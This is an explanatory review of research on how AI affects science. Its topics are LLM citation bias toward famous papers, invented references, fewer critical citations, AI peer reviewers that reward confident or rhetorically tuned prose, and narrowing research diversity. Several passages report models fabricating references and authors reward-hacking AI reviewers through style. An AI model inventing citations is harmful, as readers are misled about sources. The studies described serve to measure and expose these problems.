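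Readers usually assume that the authors knew the cited work and chose it for a reason. If a model suggested it, the authors may know its findings only from the model's account. But a model that departs from the authors' reference list has not necessarily made a mistake, because human lists are an imperfect standard too. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge rated only 51% of author-cited papers at least moderately relevant, partly because authors also cite software and foundational work.

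### References from memory

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the abstracts and introductions of 166 machine learning papers, with the 3,066 references replaced by anonymous markers, and asked it to suggest a source for each marker. The papers had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorized their reference lists. About 64% of the suggested sources existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' own references.

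*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment across many fields. The team gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper contained, 274,951 in all. About 43% of the suggested references existed. Of those that did, about 90% were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

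Famous papers are easier for a model to recall correctly, so excluding invented references could create this bias by itself. To check, the researchers compared the real references the model suggested for each paper with an equal number of that paper's own most-cited references. The model's suggestions still had a higher median citation count.

The suggested references were about as close to the papers' topics as the authors' own, but of the suggestions that were real publications, fewer than 9% appeared in the paper's reference list. The model favored highly cited work in every field. It also reproduced some differences between fields, such as how often authors cite themselves, though at lower rates. As with wording, if models send sociologists to highly cited sociology and physicists to highly cited physics, each field could narrow without the two becoming more alike.

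Newer models also tend to suggest famous work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models in four subject areas where the typical paper has 50 to 100 citations. The median citation count of the models' confirmed references ranged from 359 to 1,132, depending on the model. It was lowest for the two models that invented the most references and highest for two GPT-5 models. A model can invent fewer references by suggesting mostly famous papers, so better accuracy may not bring more variety.

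### Fewer citations that disagree

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also change what citations are for. They removed 63,944 sentences containing citations, one at a time, from 1,746 language-technology papers from 2025. They gave six models the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side, and had them write a replacement with the same number of references. Another model labeled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

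The table shows how many references the researchers could match to a real publication, how many citation sentences were contrasting, and how often a model's replacement for a contrasting sentence was also contrasting.

| Source | References matched | Contrasting sentences | Contrasts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 87% | 19% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 17% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71% | 11% | 38% |
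| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 13% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 11% | 35% |

One paper cited a study arguing that language models cannot make decisions using theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. GPT-5.1 instead cited a paper reporting that such abilities had emerged in language models. The replacement fits the surrounding text, but a reader would no longer learn that the models' ability is in dispute.

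A model given only two neighboring sentences may have no sign that the authors disagree with someone, and could default to the most common kind of citation. That is probably not the whole explanation, because most human citations merely mention a source, yet five of the six models overused *supporting* ones. Supporting citations made up 21% of the authors' sentences and as many as 41% of a model's. Giving GPT-5.1 the full paragraph and the abstract also did not make it more critical.

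When the authors cited work they disagreed with, they tended to choose recent, less famous papers. The models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older for these citations. The models also cited the authors' own papers and those of direct collaborators in at most 1.6% of cases, compared with 7 to 10% for the authors. Citing fewer of these papers could bring in outside views, though a researcher's earlier papers are often the right source for a method.

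All the papers came from language technology. The loss of contrast would matter more in philosophy, where answering an opponent is often the main point of a paper.

### When models can search

Many tools now search for papers instead of relying on the model's memory. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search for 599 of the sentences. Its share of contrasting citations was 10.2% with search and 10.9% without, so finding real papers did not make its citations more critical. They did not report whether search reduced its bias toward famous work.

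AI tools that search for references have their own biases. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared AI tools with a human review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings hot air from Spain to northwestern Europe. The tools found most of the important articles, but they found recent ones more often than older ones and had far better access to some publishers' articles than to others'. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) warns that relying on papers available online tends to exclude books, chapters and older literature. This would probably hurt historians more than computer scientists.

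How much a tool finds depends on its design. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found only 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and three newer agents found at most 25%. A system in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* read the whole paper and followed its references to further papers, which let it find about ten times as many of the cited papers as an ordinary search.

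After a search, the model still has to choose which results to cite. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, isolated this step with 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training one model on another's outputs. Eleven models from three companies wrote short reviews and position pieces, each time citing at most 10 papers from a random set of 30. The researchers gave them the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

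The 12 most popular papers received 23 to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. The papers each model cited most often were largely the same, even across companies. The best combination of models still left 55% of the excess concentration, so using a variety of tools would only partly solve the problem.

Eight human experts chose papers for 53 of the tasks, and the papers they chose most often received almost exactly the share of choices expected by chance. However, one expert completed most of these tasks, and all the papers were on one topic. A shared preference could also reflect sound judgment about which papers are most useful. When the researchers removed the limit of ten papers, the models cited nearly all of them and the concentration disappeared.

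### What authors who use models cite

The experiments above measure what models suggest. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied what authors published. They analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers shared before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024 and counted authors as AI users from their first abstract with clear signs of AI use. Compared with similar authors without such signs, these authors then posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

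The study also found that polished prose had become a misleading sign of quality. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research, but referees may simply dislike dense prose that looks machine-written.

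The findings on citation seem to contradict the experiments. After authors started using AI, the works they cited were on average 0.38 years newer than expected and had about 2% fewer citations. The authors were also 12% more likely to cite books, though this effect was not statistically significant on SSRN.

Reading habits changed in a similar way after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. People who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often than expected from the trend among Google users, and they opened newer and less-cited papers.

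#### The role of existing habits

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, followed 71,133 authors. They compared authors whose abstracts consistently showed fewer signs of AI than predicted with those whose abstracts consistently did not. Before 2023, the first group's references were already 0.75 years older on average than the second group's. By 2025–2026 the gap had grown to 1.59 years, mostly because the second group's references had become newer. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore attribute to AI a difference that partly existed before 2023.

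Kusumegi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing each author's papers with that author's earlier ones, but their method cannot fully rule out other changes that happened at the same time. For example, an author might move into a fast-growing topic, start using AI and cite newer papers because the topic is new. The researchers say they have not established causation.

#### Invented references

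The citation results also leave out invented references, because the team counted only citations it could confirm as real, according to *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

Several of the same researchers studied invented references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They searched for the titles of 111 million references and measured how far the share without a match had risen above its pre-ChatGPT level. From this they estimated that 146,932 invented references would enter four large collections in 2025. By August of that year, invented references made up 1.9% of references on SSRN and 0.2 to 0.4% in the other three.

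Real scientists named in invented references had on average 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The real references in papers with invented references also leaned toward prominent authors. This fits the memory experiments better than it fits the results of Kusumegi and colleagues.

### How both findings can be true

When a model recalls a reference from memory, it reproduces text it saw in training. A title that appeared in thousands of reference lists is much easier to reproduce than one that appeared in three, so a model working from memory can favor famous papers. A search engine can find an obscure paper if the paper's text matches the query, so it may lead researchers to newer and less-cited work they would otherwise have missed.

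A reference list can mix both. Suppose 25% of the papers an author would normally cite are in the top 1%, compared with 60% of those a model suggests from memory and 15% of those found by search. If 10% of the references come from the model's memory, 35% from search and 55% from the author, the share in the top 1% is

0.10 × 60% + 0.35 × 15% + 0.55 × 25% = 25%

The average is the same as before, although AI supplied nearly half the references. The 60% comes from an experiment, and the other figures are invented.

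Authors can also reject suggestions, such as an obvious classic or a paper that does not support their claim, whereas the experiments recorded every suggestion. Kusumegi and colleagues detected AI use from the wording of abstracts, so some of their "users" may have asked only for help with English and found every reference themselves.

The distinction between memory and search does not fully explain these findings. Invented references rose fastest from mid-2024, when Kusumegi and colleagues' data end. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this faster rise may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants. A tool that can search may still fill in a reference from memory. No study described here compared current models with and without search to see whether search makes their references less concentrated on famous papers.

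### Citation habits across fields

None of these studies tests whether fields' citation habits have become more alike since authors adopted AI. Kusumegi and colleagues come closest by reporting results for three archives. If authors on arXiv and bioRxiv now cite more books while those on SSRN do not, the natural sciences may have moved slightly toward the habits of book-citing fields. But the SSRN result does not rule out a change there, and SSRN combines law, economics and the humanities.

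Chen and colleagues found that authors with more signs of AI use drew their citations from a wider range of subfields, and that by 2025–2026 this difference was more than twice as large as before 2023. If this continued, reference lists would become less specific to a field, but a biologist who cites a statistics paper has not necessarily adopted statisticians' standards.

*AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) compares authors with themselves and within their fields, to separate the effect of AI from changes in who is publishing. This design suits that purpose, but a test of convergence has to compare the fields' averages, and the design removes the differences between them. The number of references per paper is also a poor measure of convergence, because it does not show whether authors cite books, preprints or journal articles.

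A better study would track the share of books cited in history, the share of recent preprints cited in computer science and, in both fields, the share of citations that dispute the cited work, separately for authors with and without signs of AI use. It would have to start well before 2022. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) found that the share of articles in established journals citing at least one preprint peaked in 2021, at nearly one in five. In a study that began in 2022, the decline from that peak could look like an effect of AI.

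## What AI reviewers reward

Authors can reject a sentence or a reference that a model suggests, but they have much less choice when a model's review counts toward acceptance. If AI reviewers consistently favor one way of stating results, papers written that way will be accepted more often and newcomers will learn from them. The preference could then become a field's norm even if most authors wrote without AI.

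### AI-written reviews at one conference

Models already write many of the peer reviews in machine learning. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading conferences. A detector had labeled 15,899 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated. It is unclear whether this broke the rules, because Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the conferences that allow reviewers to use models, while *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes AI-generated reviews as forbidden there.

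The latter study compared about 9,000 AI-generated reviews with 9,000 human reviews of the same papers. The AI scores averaged 4.43 and the human scores 4.13. The difference is 0.3 points, although the abstract reports it as a full point.

The reviews also differed in what they praised and criticized. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to name clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability, meaning whether a method still works on much larger problems. The difference in attention to reproducibility bears more directly on epistemic norms than word counts do, because reproducibility is a standard of evidence. But a remark in a review may have little influence, and GPT-4o, the model that sorted the remarks into categories, may have misclassified some.

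Some AI comments are close to boilerplate. When Baumann and colleagues had models review 60 ICLR papers, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of them. The most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. Authors who expect such questions can answer them in advance, whether or not they matter for the paper. The effect was much weaker in the AI-generated reviews that ICLR actually received, which were only slightly more alike than the other reviews (0.486 against 0.467 on a similarity scale), perhaps because reviewers used different models and prompts.

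### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how AI reviewers respond to hedging. They took 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident version of each paper, with fewer hedges and more boosters, and a cautious version with the reverse. They instructed it to leave every result, number and citation unchanged. Six models then reviewed one version at a time and gave each an overall rating from 1 to 10.

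The table shows how often each version received the higher rating (the remaining papers were ties) and then the average ratings, including those for the authors' originals.

| Reviewer | Confident higher | Cautious higher | Original | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
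| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Confident versions won between 1.3 and 7 times as often as cautious ones. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%. All six models also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, so the preference extended beyond writing quality.

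Some of the reversals are noise. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the confident version of 15.1% of papers and only the cautious version of 10.1%. But when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The cautious versions were also far more cautious than the originals, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words against 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. An author deciding how to write therefore learns more from comparing each version with the original. Every model rated the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the confident versions significantly below the originals. Making an ordinary machine learning paper bolder would thus gain little or nothing with most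 of these reviewers. The experiment mainly shows that the models penalize papers with far more hedging than is usual in the field.

This comparison is also flawed, because the rewrites omitted every reference to an appendix, as instructed, while the originals kept theirs. No reviewer saw an appendix, but a model may still credit the authors with further experiments if it reads that they are in Appendix B.

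Reviewers may also be partly right to penalize caution, since a hedge should reflect the evidence. In a sample rewrite of the researchers' own introduction, a method "preserving" a paper's content became one "seeking to preserve" it. The method was the same, but a reviewer could fairly ask whether it had preserved the content.

To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, the researchers had a program insert or delete them and had three models review the results. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings from all three models, but so did adding boosters to the cautious versions. With GPT-5.5, added hedges lowered the ratings of 23% of papers and raised those of 7%, while added boosters lowered 21% and raised 7%. Words inserted by a program can make sentences clumsier, so awkward prose may explain part of the apparent penalty for hedges. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted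 much more strongly to hedges than to boosters.

Sounding like a native speaker made little difference to the AI reviewers. The researchers also made versions with either the wider vocabulary typical of native writers or the narrower one typical of non-native writers. No model significantly favored either, although four of the six rated the native versions as clearer. The test could have detected a bias, since the native versions won 6.8 times as often when the researchers told GPT-5.5 to put substantial weight on style. Neither version contained grammatical errors, so papers with such errors might still fare worse.

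### Qualifications that raise scores

Liao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Models often add qualifications when asked to revise a paragraph for peer review. In this experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the revised paragraphs from 1 to 10. When GPT-6 Astra had addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, its rewrites scored 1.22 points higher overall and 1.84 points higher for soundness than when it had only polished the text.

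The two kinds of rewrite differed in more than caution, so the researchers had another model, Grok 4.7, delete only the ungrounded qualifications, such as "in the evaluated settings". Across 144 pairs of paragraphs by four models, the deletions lowered the overall score by 0.82 and the soundness score by 1.12.

Deleting qualifications also shortened the paragraphs by roughly a fifth on average, so AI reviewers may have scored them lower because they prefer longer texts. The overall score fell by 0.41 in the third of pairs with the fewest words deleted and by 1.24 in the third with the most. Length may therefore matter, but paragraphs that lost more words had usually lost more qualifications too.

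The reviewers' comments suggest that caution itself contributed to the higher scores. Reviewers complained of overclaiming 0.73 times per review in GPT-6 Astra's polished paragraphs and 0.31 times in the more cautious ones. Complaints about too much hedging rose from 0.05 to 0.26 per review, but even the reviews that made this complaint about the cautious paragraphs gave higher scores on average than the polished ones received. Liao and colleagues did not have the reviewers score the authors' original paragraphs, so the cautious rewrites may not have improved on those.

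### How both results can hold

A hedging word, as in "may improve accuracy", weakens a claim without giving a reason, whereas an explicit limit, as in "improves accuracy on the two datasets tested", specifies where the claim holds. A reviewer could reasonably mark down hedging words and reward explicit limits. The cautious papers in the first experiment gained mostly hedging words, while the paragraphs in the second lost mostly explicit limits and statements of what the results did not show.

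An experiment by Baumann and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 the 60 ICLR papers, each with an AI review, and had the models rewrite the text without adding new research. Scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. The rewritten papers contained more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", but also more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust".

However, explicit limits do not always help. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR papers in opposite directions on six features of style. Five models then reviewed the rewritten papers. The table shows the average change from the original paper's rating on a ten-point scale.

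| Feature | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Narrowing claims meant tying them more closely to the settings the authors had tested. Some of the qualifications that raised scores in Liao and colleagues' experiment were very similar, but here the change lowered scores by 0.29 points.

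The amount of text the reviewer sees probably explains much of the difference. Claude Sonnet 5, a reviewer in both experiments, gave paragraphs lower scores once they had lost their qualifications. But among whole papers that it had first rated between 4 and 7, it rated the narrower versions 0.24 to 0.34 points below the broader ones under the standard instructions. A reviewer with only one paragraph cannot check a broad claim against the paper's tables, so a stated limit may be all that keeps the claim in line with the visible evidence. A reviewer with the whole paper can check the tables, and may read an extra limit as an admission of weakness.

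The reviewers' instructions also differed. Liao and colleagues told their reviewers to assume that the numbers were correct and to judge soundness by whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, which is close to telling them to reward cautious claims. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used ordinary conference criteria and warned their reviewers not to give vague sections the benefit of the doubt.

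For whole papers, changing the instructions has made little difference so far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred confident versions about as strongly when the researchers cut the criteria and the warning. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, in which they told reviewers to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation in itself. It lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but left the penalties for caution about the same. Neither team tried the definition of soundness from the paragraph experiment.

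To tell these explanations apart, researchers could add either hedging words or explicit limits to the same passages, then have the same models review each version alone and within the whole paper, under both sets of instructions.

### How a preference could spread

Even a moderate preference for one style can change how a field writes if authors imitate accepted papers. Suppose half the authors in a field write confidently and half cautiously, and their research is equally good. Suppose also, for illustration, that an AI reviewer would accept 30% of papers whichever style they were written in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version. Adding these to the 30% gives acceptance rates of 51.0% for confident papers and 32.8% for cautious ones.

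If each year's authors choose a confident or cautious style in proportion to its share of the previous year's accepted papers, the ratio of confident to cautious authors grows by a factor of 51.0/32.8, or about 1.55, each year. The table compares this with a conference where the AI reviewer decides a fifth of submissions and the other decisions ignore style.

| Share of authors who write confidently | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
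|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer decides every case | 50% | 61% | 71% | 79% |
| AI reviewer decides a fifth of cases | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Selection would probably be weaker than this in practice, because real papers in one field differ much less than the versions in the experiment. The people who make the final decisions may also discount AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues calculated that, given one accepted and one rejected ICLR paper, the average human score would identify the accepted one about 82% of the time and the average AI score about 71%.

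Authors could also adapt faster than the table assumes, because they don't have to wait to see which papers are accepted. They can have a model review a draft and rewrite it in response, which cost about $0.25 per paper in Baumann and colleagues' experiment. The rewriting raised the average similarity between the papers' abstracts and introductions by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. However, this increase came from the models that did the rewriting, and the experiment does not show that papers scored higher because they were more alike.

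Human referees have stylistic preferences too. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. But Baumann and colleagues argue that people's biases differ and partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data share the same biases. In their experiment, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

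That argument matters even more for differences between fields, because sociologists and engineers, whose papers have always gone to different referees, might have to satisfy the same few models. But nobody in these studies gave the confident and cautious versions to human reviewers, so it is unknown whether models penalize hedging more than people do.

### Testing reviewers in other fields

All these experiments used computer science papers, most from one machine learning conference. The nearest thing to wider evidence is a study by Kousha and Thelwall, described by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, which found that in many fields ChatGPT's ratings of research were more closely associated with text length and complexity than experts' ratings were. This is a correlation across different papers, and it does not concern hedging.

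The cautious versions' rate of 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words was extreme for machine learning, but Hyland found the same rate in microbiology and higher ones in sociology and philosophy. The counts used different word lists, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, an AI reviewer that held every paper to machine learning's standard for hedging would mark down ordinary sociology papers. Historians would find it hardest to adapt, because they can't replace "probably" with a list of the datasets they tested. But models may have learned what each field's papers usually look like and judge them by that standard, in which case AI review would reinforce the differences between fields.

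Researchers could test whether AI reviewers favor the same amount of hedging in every field. They could take papers from mathematics, medicine, sociology and history, for example, and prepare four versions of each paper, one hedged at each field's typical rate. Specialists would check that every version kept the original results and the limits on them. If each field's papers scored best at that field's usual rate, AI review would preserve the different conventions. If the same rate scored best in every field, AI review would push the fields toward a single convention. Specialists in each field would also have to rate the versions, to show whether the models' preferences differed from theirs.

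A second part of the study would test AI reviewers' standards directly by planting errors that one field treats as serious and another might overlook. A medical paper could draw a causal conclusion from observational data, and a history paper could base its argument on a single unreliable source. If AI reviewers caught the errors that matter in machine learning but missed those that matter in other fields, authors in those fields would have less reason to avoid them.

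Conferences have begun to run trials of AI help in peer review. Baumann and colleagues describe one at NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference, which randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with free use of a model or with structured help from one. Senior reviewers then judge the reviews without knowing how each reviewer worked. The trial could be extended by giving some reviewers a more heavily hedged version of the same paper, which would show whether AI help changes how people respond to caution. Outside computer science, such a trial would need journals to cooperate, because few of them publish rejected manuscripts and their reviews the way ICLR does.

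## Whether research itself is becoming less diverse

A field could keep its standards of evidence and still lose something if its members all came to study the same questions or use the same methods. Language models might cause this by giving many researchers the same ideas, and AI in general might do so by making some kinds of research much easier than others. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when a loss of diversity would matter.

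### Dividing the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or guess at the structure by building toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so everyone uses them, and nobody finds the structure. Each chemist has chosen sensibly, but the community would have done better if a few of them had built models.

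In an invented example, exactly one of two methods can solve a problem. Method A is right with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.4. Each researcher using the right method independently has a 30% chance of solving the problem, so the probability that at least one of *n* such researchers solves it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. The table shows what ten researchers can achieve.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of a solution |
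|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.83 |

The tenth researcher on A adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success, while the first on B adds 12. Kitcher gives a general formula for cases like this one. If *N* researchers are available, and *n* of them on a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), the best number to put on the first method is

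*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each method is the right one, and *k* measures how quickly extra people improve the odds. In the example, *k* is about 0.357 and the formula gives 5.6, so six is the best whole number.

Dividing researchers between methods does not always raise the chance of success. With only two researchers, the chance is 30.6% if both work on method A and 30% if they split up. Kitcher also considers methods that yield little until a critical mass of people work on them. If methods need the whole community's effort to reach their potential, everyone should join the more promising one.

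Kitcher also assumes that people will recognize the right answer once someone finds it. This assumption fits questions about a molecule better than questions about the causes of a revolution, on which historians may never agree. Keeping several approaches in history may still be worthwhile, since each can expose the weak points of the others, but Kitcher's arithmetic does not show that it is.

Nobody assigns scientists to methods in this way, so Kitcher asks whether people with "baser motives" than the love of truth might do more for the community. If the researchers on the successful method share the credit equally, and each chooses the method with the larger expected share, seven will choose A and three will choose B, because each person who joins A reduces the expected share of everyone else on it. The chance of success is then 0.81, close to the best possible.

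That result requires the researchers to know how many others have chosen each method and to agree about the odds. If they didn't know one another's choices, all ten would pick A. Weisberg's research summary *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that small changes to two such assumptions make Kitcher's model, and a related one by Michael Strevens, behave quite differently. Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon conclude that the models do not show that competition for credit produces the best division of labor.

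In Weisberg and Muldoon's alternative model, scientists explore an unknown landscape of possible approaches. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best way to search, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that dividing the work helps.

Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that scientists cannot easily switch methods, so training and recruitment matter as well as incentives. AI tools might make switching easier, and researchers could then spread out more or all move faster to whichever method looked best at the time.

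### Sharing the same results

A research community can also abandon a good approach because all its members see the same discouraging result. In 1954, a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause of ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the bacteria poorly. Decades passed before doctors accepted that an infection causes most ulcers and that antibiotics can cure them.

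In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study how the spread of results affects a group's chance of reaching the truth. For example, doctors might have to choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. They prescribe whichever they currently think is better and update their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If the new drug is better but they all give up on it, nobody collects more evidence about it, and the mistake becomes permanent.

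In Zollman's simulations of doctors testing a new and better drug, groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner but were more often wrong. An unlucky run of patients could lead the whole group to abandon the new drug at once. When each doctor heard from only two colleagues, some missed the misleading results and kept using the drug, and their later results could persuade the others to use it again.

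*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Limiting communication helped only when a small number of researchers, collecting little data at a time, compared two almost equally good options. In Zollman's simulations, the better drug worked 50.1% of the time. At that rate, it would look no better than the old drug in almost half of all groups of 1,000 patients. If it worked 55% of the time, that would happen in fewer than one group in 1,000, and limiting communication between doctors would only slow them down.

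Disagreement can also do harm if it lasts too long. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that whatever keeps scientists pursuing different approaches can also delay agreement on one that works. After bacteria were found to cause most stomach ulcers, for example, patients would have gained nothing if half of all researchers had kept studying stomach acid just for variety.

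These models concern which methods people try and which results they see, and an AI edit that makes two papers sound alike doesn't change either of those. A field whose members all relied on one AI model's account of the literature would be more like Zollman's fully connected group, because a mistake in that account would reach everyone at once.

### Research that uses AI methods

The largest study of AI and the range of scientific topics is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature*. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

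To find papers that used AI, they trained a small language model, BERT, on papers from AI journals and conferences, then used it to classify the rest by title and abstract. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Twelve experts labeled a sample of papers, with three experts per paper, and agreed almost perfectly. BERT had an F1 score of 0.875 against their labels.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier. The advantages in output and citations remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. A well-funded laboratory, for example, can both publish more papers and buy more computing.

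The researchers then measured how widely the papers varied in content. They used text embeddings, which place papers with similar content close together, to compare random samples of AI papers with random samples of other papers from the same discipline. The typical AI sample spanned a region 4.63% narrower than the typical sample of other papers. AI papers were less varied in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

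They also looked at pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work, such as two biology papers that both cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. A pair counts as engaged if one of the papers also cites the other. About 9% of all sampled pairs were engaged, and the rate was 22% lower among papers citing AI research. This rate is based on citations between papers, so it doesn't directly measure how much scientists talk or work together.

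#### What the 4.63% means

The comparison shows that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. The University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, overstates this finding in its summary, which says that AI adoption "shrinks the volume of scientific topics studied overall". The total range would shrink only if AI research replaced work on more varied questions. Papers that did not use AI made up more than 99% of the collection, although the share using AI has grown quickly.

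Even the narrower range of AI papers may partly reflect how the researchers selected them. Papers that mention neural networks share some vocabulary, which brings them closer together in an embedding regardless of topic. Papers selected for using electron microscopes would probably also cover a narrower range than a random sample. Comparing AI with several other popular methods would show whether its effect is unusual.

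Hao and colleagues offer a plausible reason why AI would concentrate research. Scientists used AI more in areas with plenty of data, but their use of it had almost no relation to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are necessarily scarce, could therefore receive less attention. This resembles the monoculture of knowing that Messeri and Crockett warn about.

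However, the later papers that cite a given AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those that cite a comparable paper without AI. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (Safari and Babaei, 2026) also cites research by Liu and others on more than 32 million papers published up to 2019, in which papers that drew more on AI tended to be more novel. Greater novelty in individual papers is compatible with less diversity overall, because each AI paper might combine ideas in an unusual way while AI papers as a group crowd into a few areas.

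#### Why this is not evidence about writing

Using AI as a research method is different from using it to edit prose. By Hao and colleagues' definition, a biologist who trains a neural network to classify cells has produced an AI paper even if she writes every word unaided, but a geologist who maps rocks by hand and has ChatGPT polish the article has not. Hao and colleagues say they miss uses of AI that a paper does not mention, and authors seldom mention polishing in a title or abstract.

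The study's dates support the same conclusion, since most of the 45 years it covers came before ChatGPT's release. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns from 2023 onward but describe those results as preliminary.

Their explanation does not apply to writing either. Neural networks need data, so they favor topics that have a lot of it, but a chatbot can polish a paper about a single fossil as easily as one about a million genomes.

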